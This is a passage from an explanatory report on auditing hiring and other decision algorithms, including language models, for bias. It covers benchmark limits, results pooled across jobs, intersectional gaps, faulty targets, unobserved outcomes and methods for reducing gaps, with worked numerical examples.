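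The newest results may look so reassuring because of the prompts used. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no bias with prompts of that kind. Those results don't show whether the same models would produce a gap if the prompt included a company's careers page. Averages can also hide differences between models. One of the five, Qwen3.5, favoured Black names by 1.0 point in Gao and colleagues' test. If it did so again and the other four treated both groups alike, the average gap would be only 0.2 points.

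Models may also respond differently when a test is obvious. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications with names from different racial groups, and the models always ranked them equally. When asked later what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect identical content. Ranking identical applications cannot show how a model would treat real applicants, who are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used applications of varying quality and balanced the racial groups across them. Only 2% of the models' unprompted answers then described the request as a fairness test.

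In these disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. If an employer lists applicants alphabetically, this order effect could create a gap between groups even if the model ignores names, because some initials are more common in some groups than in others.

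### What question-answering benchmarks measure

Developers often test for bias with a benchmark, a standard set of questions that lets them compare models. One of the best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) reports that BBQ has 58,492 questions covering nine characteristics, such as age and race, and two combinations of them. Each question has three possible answers: one that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown".

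Some questions come with an ambiguous text. If it mentions a girl and a boy in a maths class but gives no information about their ability, the correct answer to "Who is better at maths?" is "unknown". Others come with a text that supplies the answer, which tests whether a stereotype overrides the evidence. For ambiguous questions, *MASCRDM* (2026) gives the bias score as

100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1),

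where r is the share of stereotypical answers among those that name a person. Zero means no overall tendency towards or against stereotypes.

Very different models can get the same score. If a model answers 90% of ambiguous questions correctly and 70% of its other answers are stereotypical, its score is 100 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4. A model that answers 50% correctly, with 54% of its other answers stereotypical, also scores 4. The second model makes unfounded guesses about people five times as often, so anyone using the benchmark should also look at accuracy.

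BBQ measures stereotypes in a model's answers, not bias in decisions such as hiring. *DeFrame* (2026) draws this distinction and uses another benchmark, 70Decisions, for yes-or-no decisions about people. A model could avoid every stereotype in BBQ and still rate women's résumés lower than men's, or it could give stereotyped answers in BBQ and rate the résumés equally.

Limited evidence suggests that benchmark results may not carry over to realistic tasks. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) compared three short tests of gender stereotypes about occupations with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English. They tested seven models from two families. In the Llama 2 family, the middle of three sizes was the least biased on every short test, but in only two of nine comparisons on the realistic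 tasks. Picking a size at random would identify the least biased model in three of nine on average. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a bias test on one writing task would not have been a reliable guide to another.

Lum and colleagues tested old models on writing tasks and did not include BBQ among their short tests, so their result doesn't establish that BBQ fails to predict hiring decisions. The experiment by Karvonen and Marks is more relevant to employers because it shows that even a hiring test can miss bias if the prompt is too simple. An employer has no good reason to accept a low bias score on a benchmark as evidence that its hiring system treats groups alike until someone shows that the benchmark predicts decisions in that particular use.

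### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that nobody can make a general-purpose language model fair across all its uses, even on one nontrivial metric, and that better tests would not solve this problem. Their claim differs from the earlier impossibility results, which concern conflicts between metrics in a single use.

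Their main argument is that a group metric such as demographic parity or equalized odds applies to a particular population. A language model has no such population, since people use it in many countries and for many kinds of decision. For example, the earlier model that used only an applicant's district had unequal selection rates because it favoured the north of the city, where most of group A lived. The same model would satisfy demographic parity in a city where both groups were spread evenly.

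Different uses also require different information. A lender may need to ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to consider a patient's. Removing information about sex from the model would help the lender but hinder the doctor. It would also be nearly impossible, because the text that language models learn from is full of direct and indirect references to sex, age and origin. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could accurately infer applicants' race and sex even after names, pronouns and other obvious signs had been removed.

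A system can be unfair even if each of its parts passes a fairness test. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants whom two language models both select, and each model selects 50% of each group. If the models select the same people in group A but their selections in group B are independent, 50% of group A will get an interview and only 25% of group B. Both models satisfy demographic parity, but the impact ratio of the whole process is 0.5.

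These arguments are persuasive against any general certificate of fairness for a language model, but much weaker against an audit of one use. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend testing models in specific contexts. They also acknowledge that they have not derived their claims mathematically, that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problems, and that they have not measured how closely a real system could meet existing definitions.

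Once an employer has chosen a job, a prompt and a group of applicants, most of the usual metrics become available again, provided it collects the missing data:

| Metric | What the employer needs for one hiring use |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Records of the system's decisions on real applicants, by group |
| Equal opportunity and equalized odds | Recruiters' judgements of a sample of selected and rejected applicants |
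| Predictive parity | Later results for the applicants whom the system selected |
| Calibration within groups | A numerical rating, and the share of suitable people at each rating; a rating of 4 out of 5 has to be converted into a probability first |
| Individual fairness | An agreed measure of similarity; a paired test covers only applicants who differ in a sign of their group |
| Counterfactual fairness | A causal model of how group membership affects the whole CV |

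An auditor can also test a system on résumés whose correct order is decided in advance. Roy and colleagues wrote résumés with known combinations of required and preferred qualifications, and 15 experts checked that the intended order made sense. If removing a required qualification does not lower a candidate's rating, the system is unreliable, even if it does well on fairness metrics. An auditor could repeat the check with names from different groups to see whether the same missing qualification lowers ratings more for some groups than for others.

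If the employer in the example replaced its hiring model with a language model, it could keep the test of true positive rates in its risk plan. But reviewing the model only before a new version goes into use, as the plan requires, would no longer be enough. A new prompt, a different rating scale, an added paragraph about the company or an instruction to be more selective could change the results as much as a new version could, so each should also trigger a new test.

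## What a passed audit can leave undetected

A model passes an audit when the auditor checks for particular gaps in particular data and finds none beyond the tolerance. Small samples can hide a gap, and so can missing records of people's race or sex. Even with large and complete data, an auditor can miss a gap by combining the wrong records, comparing the wrong groups or relying on the wrong outcome.

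### Results pooled across jobs

An auditor who combines results from several jobs can find equal selection rates that none of the jobs has. Suppose a model screens applicants for a warehouse job and an office job, with 1,000 applicants from each group for each job:

| Job | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40% | 60% | 0.67, for group A |
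| Office | 60% | 40% | 0.67, for group B |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

The model fails the four-fifths rule in each job, but when the two jobs are combined, it selects both groups at the same rate and passes. Group B's better chances in the warehouse don't help a group B applicant who wants the office job.

The best evidence that pooling hides gaps in practice comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. From December 2018 to December 2022, about 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications through pymetrics for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company trained its models to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in a role played the games from how random people in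 its database played them. A model then scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation.

With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio, for Black applicants relative to White applicants, is 0.90, well above the 0.8 threshold for passing. pymetrics had reached the same conclusion in its own published analysis. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was still statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

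| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with enough data on race | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Further recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

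The 11,513 further recommendations would have raised the pooled rate for Black applicants to about 60%, above the rate for White applicants. The modest overall gap therefore averaged large gaps in some positions with small or reversed gaps in others. Pooling by occupation hid almost as much. In computing and mathematical jobs, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, although 8 of the 48 positions showed adverse impact.

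pymetrics had tried to prevent this. Its games ask for no name or CV, and it aims to remove bias from every model it produces. Outside researchers, in a study that pymetrics funded, had inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. A constraint that holds on training data may fail for the people who later apply, but Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models, so they can't say what went wrong. Its owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*.

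About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues had to leave out both people and whole positions, so they expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact. The counts are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who reported their race fared differently from those who didn't. The applicants also lived in many countries, including India and the United Kingdom, so some of these positions may fall outside US employment law.

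Auditors can fix this by calculating the ratio for each position and reporting how many positions fail. Employers buying a screening tool should ask the vendor for the figures on their own jobs. Bana told Smith (2026), in an interview in *Q&A*, that buyers tend to accept an audit's finding without questioning it, and that she had expected this vendor to be an example of best practice.

### The same people rejected everywhere

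Even separate audits of all 1,746 positions would not show whether the same people were repeatedly rejected. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have received none. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% received none, though that is only about 20 people.

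Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to the employers' reliance on one vendor. They compared it with an experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and a strong applicant will do well with many employers even if each judges independently. Without a measure of applicants' quality, nobody can tell how much of the excess comes from the shared vendor.

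A simulation addresses part of this objection. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 of its models on 939 applicants, and each applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 models. However, people tend to apply for related jobs. Among positions linked by shared applicants, a person would have to apply to 25 to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

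An employer cannot tell from its own records whether the same applicants are being rejected everywhere they apply. A vendor can check this across its clients by tracking each applicant under an anonymous number and comparing how often applicants are rejected by every client they apply to with the rate expected by chance. Comparing groups would not be enough, because the people rejected everywhere may have no protected characteristic in common.

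### Gaps at the intersection of two groups

Pooling can also hide differences between people who apply for the same job. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example: a model that selects every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the selection rates are:

| | Men | Women | All |
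|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by sex can both find no gap even when Black women and white men have no chance of selection. If suitable people are spread evenly across the four combinations of race and sex, a test of equal opportunity by race or by sex also finds no gap in this case.

Milder versions of this problem occur in real models. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments by Kearns and colleagues in which common methods for correcting bias often equalised results for each characteristic on its own but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of characteristics.

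In the pymetrics data, only 0.6% of women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against women, so an audit by sex alone would have suggested that women faced little adverse impact. But 43.8% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. That is well above the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, though part of the difference comes from the method. Black women are compared with the combination of race and sex that has the highest selection rate, and the highest of many rates tends to be higher than the highest of a few. The figure for Black men was 35.4%, so the gaps were related more to race than to sex.

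Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, many with very few members, so testing every combination is difficult. Kearns and colleagues instead treat the search for affected subgroups as a prediction problem. The auditor trains a second model to predict the first model's decisions from protected characteristics alone. If the second model does better than chance, the people it predicts will be selected form a subgroup with an unusual selection rate. To look for unequal false positive rates, the auditor repeats the process using only the unsuitable people.

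Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for a group the model treats unfairly is as hard as a learning problem for which no fast method is likely to work in every case. A search that finds no such group therefore doesn't prove that none exists. In practice, ordinary methods such as logistic regression often solve such problems well enough. The auditor also has to limit the search to groups that a fairly simple rule can describe. Otherwise, any imperfect model would be unfair to the group of everyone it had misjudged.

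One experiment used data about 1,994 US communities and a model that predicted which ones had high rates of violent crime. One program searched for subgroups, defined by 18 characteristics such as racial composition, that had unusual false positive rates. Another adjusted the model to shrink each gap found. Removing the subgroup gaps raised the model's error rate from about 12% to 21%, compared with 30% for a model that predicted low crime everywhere.

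The measure weights these gaps by subgroup size, which makes it easier to estimate but less protective of small subgroups. A gap of 50 percentage points in a group that makes up 2% of the population counts as only 1 point. An auditor who uses the search should also report the unweighted gap for any small group of particular concern.

### The wrong target

An audit can compare the right groups on the right task and still pass a harmful model if the model's target is a poor measure of what matters. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The model did not use race. It predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year as a proxy for the patient's need.

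At the hospital they studied, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, and their figures show how the model would have done in several common audits:

| Audit | Result |
|---|---|
| Calibration, using cost | Pass: at the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients |
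| Selection rates | No sign of harm to Black patients: about 4.5% of them qualified automatically, compared with 2.8% of White patients |
| Paired test that changes only the recorded race | Pass: race was not an input |

Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so White patients qualified at 0.63 times the rate of Black patients. Under the four-fifths rule, that ratio would even have indicated adverse impact against White patients. An auditor who calculated error rates from the cost data would have relied on the same faulty target as the model.

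Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by checking the scores against a second outcome, the patients' health, using diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. This happened because the model predicted cost, and care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions. The better the model predicted cost, the more it understated Black patients' illness. Earlier research suggests several causes of the lower spending, including practical barriers to care and lower trust in the health system.

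To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of the automatic places from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, credit a better target with the whole simulated rise in Black patients' share to 46.5%. No real model could achieve that rise just by changing its target, because the simulation used health data that would not be available in advance. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with total cost as the target, 21.0% with avoidable cost, and 26.7% with chronic conditions, so the choice of target still nearly doubled their share.

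The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

An auditor can use the same method wherever a second outcome exists. If a hiring model predicts managers' ratings, the employer could compare sales, error rates or results on an anonymously marked work test among people with similar scores. If group B does better than group A at the same score, the ratings probably undervalue group B.

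The second outcome may also be flawed. Patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, so a count of chronic conditions could understate Black patients' needs as well. Laboratory results helped because they measure more directly how severe an illness is. If there is no second outcome, the auditor can at least follow Ragnedda and Ruiu's advice and ask who chose the target, what alternatives they considered and why they thought the target represented the real aim.

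### Outcomes that nobody observes

Obermeyer and colleagues could examine the health of patients whether or not the model had selected them. An employer has no such data on the applicants it rejects. Suppose it knows only that 240 of the 300 people it selected from group B were suitable. Its records fit both of these possibilities, and many others:

| Group B | 60 suitable people rejected | 160 suitable people rejected |
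|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 240/300 = 80% | 240/400 = 60% |

In the first case, the model treats suitable people in both groups alike. In the second, it falls far outside the 5-point tolerance, but the selection rates and predictive values are the same. Without any information about the 700 rejected applicants, an audit can only place group B's true positive rate somewhere between 26% and 100%.

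The same gap in knowledge can affect the model's training. Because pymetrics used current employees as its examples of good workers, people the employer had never hired could not count as successes, even if they would have done well. Bana told Smith that these workforces probably weren't very diverse to begin with, although the researchers had no data on this.

She advises employers to let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they do. If the employer in the example interviewed 100 of the 700 people it had rejected from group B, it should find about 9 suitable people in the first case and 23 in the second, a large enough difference to tell the two cases apart. The sample is too small to check a tolerance of 5 points, because with 9 suitable people in it, the true positive rate for group B could still be anywhere from about 70% to 91%.

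Recruiters have to choose at random which rejected applicants to interview. If they picked the most promising ones, they would overestimate how many suitable people the model rejects and make it look worse than it is. An interview also shows only whether someone seems suitable. To see how rejected applicants perform, the employer would have to hire some of them, knowing that most would probably do badly. A lender could limit its losses by making small loans to a few of the people it would normally refuse. Randomly releasing defendants who would normally be detained would be much harder to justify.

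Under its risk plan, the employer instead has two recruiters judge every applicant, which costs less. A small random trial would show how much to trust their judgements.

Selection can also change the outcome. If a care programme made its patients healthier, they would later look less needy than they were when selected, and the model would seem to have chosen badly. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks and ruled out a large effect of this kind. An employer that trains its hires should expect the opposite problem, since some of them will become suitable only because they were selected, and the model will seem to have chosen well.

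### What people do with the scores

An audit of a model's recommendations covers only part of the hiring decision. Bommasani and colleagues set the cutoff between "recommend" and "do not recommend", as pymetrics does in its own published results, but some clients divided applicants into three or five tiers. Using a different cutoff can change the audit's result. Suppose a model recommends 50% of group A and 45% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.9, and marks 20% of group A and 10% of group B as "highly recommended". If recruiters call only the top tier, the ratio is 0.5.

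Employers also differ in how closely they follow a score. Bommasani and colleagues assume that an applicant without a recommendation has little chance, which is plausible when a position attracts 2,400 applications on average. In a study they cite of smaller applicant pools, people ranked in the bottom half made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time. They also note mixed findings on the overall effect. Some studies found that following an algorithm led to better or less conventional hires, while another found that people using algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people deciding alone.

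Organisations often count on human review to catch a model's mistakes. The hospital data give some reason for doubt. Patients with scores in the top 45% but below the automatic threshold went to their doctors, who saw information from their records and decided whether to enrol them. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who entered the programme with those whom other rules would have chosen:

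| How patients enter the programme | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% |
| Worst predicted health among all patients | 29.2% |

Actual enrolment barely differed from random selection among patients with similar scores, and chance could easily explain the difference. Doctors had access to information about patients' health that the score missed, but on average it did little to correct the racial gap. Doctors may not be responsible for all of this shortfall, because enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as where a patient received primary care.

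For an auditor to see the effect of human decisions, the employer has to record the tier shown to the recruiter, the recruiter's decision, the interview result and the job offer, as well as the score. The auditor can then calculate selection rates at every stage and compare applicants with similar scores. If recruiters call 60% of group A's applicants who score about 0.7 but only 40% of group B's, the gap arises after scoring, and retraining the model would not remove it.

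### Why a longer checklist is not proof

An auditor could respond to these problems by adding more tests. The theorem by Smola and Smola, mentioned earlier, shows that no finite list can rule out every difference between two groups. A small example contains the main idea. Suppose the only things recorded about applicants are whether they have a degree and whether they have long experience:

| | Both | Degree only | Experience only | Neither |
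|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Group B | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Difference, in points | −10 | +10 | +10 | −10 |

Half of each group has a degree, and half of each group has long experience. A model that selects on either qualification alone therefore satisfies demographic parity. But a model that requires both qualifications selects 25% of group A and 35% of group B.

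The proof treats the last row of the table as a vector, δ. A criterion is another list of numbers, v, with one number for each type of applicant. For "has a degree", v is (1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the gap between the groups on that criterion:

v · δ = (1 × −10) + (1 × 10) + (0 × 10) + (0 × −10) = 0.

The groups satisfy a criterion when this product is zero, which means that v is at right angles to δ. Even if they satisfy every criterion on a list, the auditor can use δ itself as the next criterion. Its product with δ is the sum of the squared differences, here 400. This sum is positive unless the groups are identical, so groups that differ always fail the new criterion. In the example, the new criterion compares people who have exactly one qualification with everyone else. People with exactly one qualification make up 50% of group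 A and 30% of group B.

For any list of criteria, there are groups that differ in this way. A list of m criteria imposes m conditions, and the requirement that each group's shares add up to 100% adds one more. With at least m + 2 types of applicant, there are more unknowns than conditions, so groups can differ and still meet every condition. The example has two criteria and four types. Detailed data can have unlimited types. For this case, Smola and Smola use vectors that have infinitely many coordinates and differ whenever the groups' data differ. The rest of the argument is the same. Unlike the conflicts between metrics, this result does not require different base rates.

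However, the failed criterion may be as harmless as average commuting distance in the earlier example. If the employer's model selects only on whether people have a degree, the different mix of degrees and experience doesn't affect anyone's chances.

Identical data for both groups would not guarantee fairness either. If managers underrated group B, its records could look the same as group A's even though its members did better work. An auditor applying the theorem's standard would find nothing wrong, but one with a second outcome measure would find a serious fault.

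An audit can also use a finite list of criteria to certify a finite set of requirements. An employer that cares about equal true positive rates among four groups can test for them directly. In the example, there are only four types of applicant, so adding a third criterion, the share of applicants with both qualifications, would be enough to show that the groups' data were identical.

Smola and Smola also found that accounting for 90% of the squared difference between the groups took 2 well-chosen criteria for COMPAS, 12 for a standard data set on US incomes and 30 for Californian census data. These criteria combine all the inputs mathematically, so an auditor would be unlikely to think of them. Comparing the averages of one input at a time in the US income data took 34 comparisons in column order, but only 4 when the input with the largest difference came first.

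A single criterion built from the groups' measured difference did better, leaving about 4% or less in all three data sets. An auditor can search similarly, using half the records to find the largest difference in how the model treats the groups and the other half to check that the difference is real. In the example, the auditor would learn whether the model treats people with one qualification differently from people with two or none. If it does, the employer would have to justify that rule by the needs of the job.

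## Reducing a gap that an audit has found

Suppose the employer's lawyers want to raise group B's impact ratio from 0.6 to at least 0.8. The employer could change the data the model learns from, the way it learns, or the threshold that turns its scores into decisions. The employer could also look for a different model or stop using a model altogether. The employer should start with the data, because the other methods can narrow a gap without anyone finding out what caused it.

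### Correct the target and the data

If the target is faulty, the employer should replace it before adjusting anything else, as the makers of the hospital model did when they stopped predicting cost alone. An employer that relies on managers' ratings might switch to anonymously marked work tests. Employers can also collect more records on groups that the training data barely cover, and drop inputs such as years of continuous service if the job doesn't require them.

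These corrections take time, but they can make the model more accurate, whereas most other methods only redistribute its mistakes. Elzayn and Goldin showed that when scores are calibrated overall, a correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one metric to another.

### Reweight the training examples

Reweighting makes some past cases count for more than others while the model learns. In a standard version, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders published in 2012, a case from group g with outcome y gets the weight

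w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

This is the share of such cases there would be if group and outcome were unrelated, divided by their actual share. In the hiring example, the weights are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 0.5 × 0.4/0.25 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.4/0.15 = 1.33 |
| Unsuitable | 0.5 × 0.6/0.25 = 1.20 | 0.5 × 0.6/0.35 = 0.86 |

After weighting, each group counts as 400 suitable and 600 unsuitable people, so the model no longer learns that belonging to group A is a sign of suitability. But if the base rates of 50% and 30% are accurate, the weighted data misrepresent the applicants, and the scores will tend to be too low for group A and too high for group B.

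If the recorded outcomes are wrong, equalising them can hide the problem. Sariola, Button and colleagues showed this in *The Illusion of Fairness*, using data from a field experiment on age discrimination. Researchers had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities, giving applicants of different ages comparable skills and experience. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30, but 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Since the applicants were comparable, the rates should have been equal.

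Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict these callbacks, as a company automating its own past practice might, and tried two corrections. The first was resampling, which is closely related to reweighting. They deleted rejected older applicants at random until both age groups had the same callback rate in the training data. The second was repairing the labels. A separate model estimated each applicant's chance of a callback if younger and if older, and the difference was the estimated effect of age. The researchers then changed some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and some older applicants' rejections to callbacks until the rates matched.

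Every trained model selected its top 16% of applicants. The table gives the younger group's false positive rate minus the older group's for a random forest model. A positive number means the model favoured younger applicants.

| Training data | Outcomes used for the test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Resampled | Original | −3.1 points |
| Resampled | Repaired | 4.2 points |
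| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

By the usual test, resampling seemed to have removed the bias against older applicants and even reversed it. When measured using repaired outcomes, the bias was as large as before. The remaining gap for a neural network was 9.5 points, which the paper's summary reports as a disparity of "≈ 10%". The usual test missed this because it treats past decisions as correct. A test based on managers' ratings has the same weakness.

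The evidence against resampling is stronger than the evidence for label repair. Sariola and colleagues repaired the training and test outcomes by the same method, which partly explains why the gap between the two is small. They aimed to change the decisions that age had most influenced, but the printed procedure picks the older applicants on whom age had the smallest estimated effect, which may be a misprint. Repair also made the model slightly worse at ranking applicants, and it requires knowing that the groups' true rates are equal, which an employer seldom knows about real applicants. An employer could run its own small experiment by asking its recruiters to judge fictitious CVs with randomly assigned ages.

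### Train under a fairness constraint

A model normally learns by minimising its prediction error. A fairness constraint adds a penalty for the gap between groups, so the model minimises

error + λ × gap,

where λ sets how much the gap matters. The hiring model has an error rate of 16% and a 20-point gap in selection rates. Suppose another version would have an error rate of 18% and a 10-point gap. With λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.18 and 0.19, so training favours the original. With λ = 0.3, they are 0.22 and 0.21, so it favours the alternative.

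A developer can train models with many values of λ and plot the lowest error achievable at each size of gap, a curve called the Pareto frontier. If a model lies above the frontier, the developer can reduce both its error and its gap. Once a model is on the frontier, narrowing the gap further makes it less accurate.

Reweighting and constrained training use group membership only while the model is being trained, so two applicants with identical files still get identical scores. This probably makes these methods easier to defend in court than separate thresholds for each group. But the constraint applies only to the training data. Some of the models that pymetrics constrained this way still had an adverse impact on later applicants.

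### Set a different threshold for each group

Separate thresholds need no retraining, so an employer can use them even if a vendor controls the model. In the detailed scores from earlier sections, 300 applicants in group B score 0.8, 200 score 0.2 and 500 score 0.04. The employer could keep selecting the 500 people in group A who score 0.8, and also accept some or all of those in group B who score 0.2:

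| Selected from group B | Impact ratio | True positive rate | False positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.6 | 80% | 8.6% | 80% |
| 400 | 0.8 | 87% | 20% | 65% |
| 500 | 1.0 | 93% | 31% | 56% |
| Group A, for comparison | | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Selecting 400 people would satisfy the four-fifths rule and equalise the false positive rates, but it would also open a gap of almost 7 points in true positive rates, more than the 5-point tolerance in the employer's risk plan. The fall in PPV is partly unavoidable because Group B has only 300 suitable applicants. If the employer selects 500 people from Group B, the group's PPV can be at most 300/500 = 60%.

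In US hiring, this method is probably illegal. Title VII forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cutoffs for them, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991, in the same law that wrote disparate impact into the statute. An employer can therefore be liable for a gap but barred from closing it in the most direct way. More generally, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) explain in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that explicitly taking a protected characteristic into account can count as disparate treatment, a separate form of discrimination from disparate impact.

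EU law allows some positive action to help disadvantaged groups, but the EU's Court of Justice interprets the exception narrowly. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that placed sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex ahead of better-qualified ones. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues argue in *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) that corrections to algorithms are often a way of preventing discrimination rather than positive action. That argument is persuasive if group B's scores are too low, because a lower threshold then corrects an error. It is much weaker in the hiring example, where the scores are accurate and the employer would be choosing applicants with a 20% chance of being suitable.

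Where the law permits separate thresholds, results vary. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a widely used program, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, in eight evaluations. They covered criminal justice, income, law school, two kinds of lending, healthcare, education and a benchmark collection, and drew on seven independent data sources. The program tried to equalise selection rates for 21 combinations of a model and an evaluation:

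| Gap in selection rates beforehand | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Between 5 and 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

In one of the best results, a law-school model's gap fell from 35 points to 3. Most of the failures with large initial gaps came from tiny groups. Narla's measure compares the highest and lowest group rates, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Among groups with at least 30 people, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 cases. The exception was a random forest that had almost memorised its training data. The program had chosen thresholds on those same records, and the failure disappeared when Narla chose them on records the model had not seen.

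In the three failures with small initial gaps, the gap widened only slightly. The largest increase was in agricultural lending, from 0.9 to 3.1 points. But that model's selection rates rose sharply. It had predicted default for about 2% of each type of business and now predicted it for 16% to 19%, although only 5% defaulted. When the program was used to equalise error rates for the same model, the gap in those rates rose from 7 to 18 points. The four combinations with small gaps came from only two data sources, so they are a weak basis for a general rule, but they suggest that an employer shouldn't apply such a program to every model as a precaution.

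Separate thresholds can also make decisions partly random. To select exactly 400 people from group B, the employer would have to draw lots among the 200 who score 0.2. ThresholdOptimizer also randomises some decisions, so otherwise identical runs can give different results, as Narla noticed. An employer that uses it should record the random seed, the number that makes a run repeatable, so that it can reproduce an individual's result.

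### Search for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap

An employer that cannot use separate thresholds can look for a less discriminatory alternative, which here means another model that serves its purpose equally well. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) explains that one usually exists because models with the same error rate can distribute their errors differently.

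The hiring model makes 320 errors, 160 of which are false positives. Suppose another model makes the same number of errors, but 56 of the false positives are in group B instead of group A. It selects 444 people from group A and 356 from group B, so the impact ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Accuracy and true positive rates don't change. This model would meet the lawyers' request, but all the additional people it selects from group B are unsuitable. Group B's PPV falls to 67%, while group A's rises to 90%. An employer that wants to help suitable people should therefore compare true positive rates as well as selection rates when it searches for another model.

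Companies may reply that they can't narrow the gap without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues calculate when this is true. They measure a model's usefulness as its overall true positive rate minus a multiple of its false positive rate. With a multiple of 1, the hiring model scores 640/800 − 160/1,200 = 0.67. A model with equal selection rates could score up to 0.83 by selecting every suitable applicant and 200 unsuitable ones from group B. The trade-off is unavoidable only for models that score above 0.83. But this calculation assumes that someone knows who is suitable, so it doesn't show that an employer could build a model that scores 0.83 with equal selection rates.

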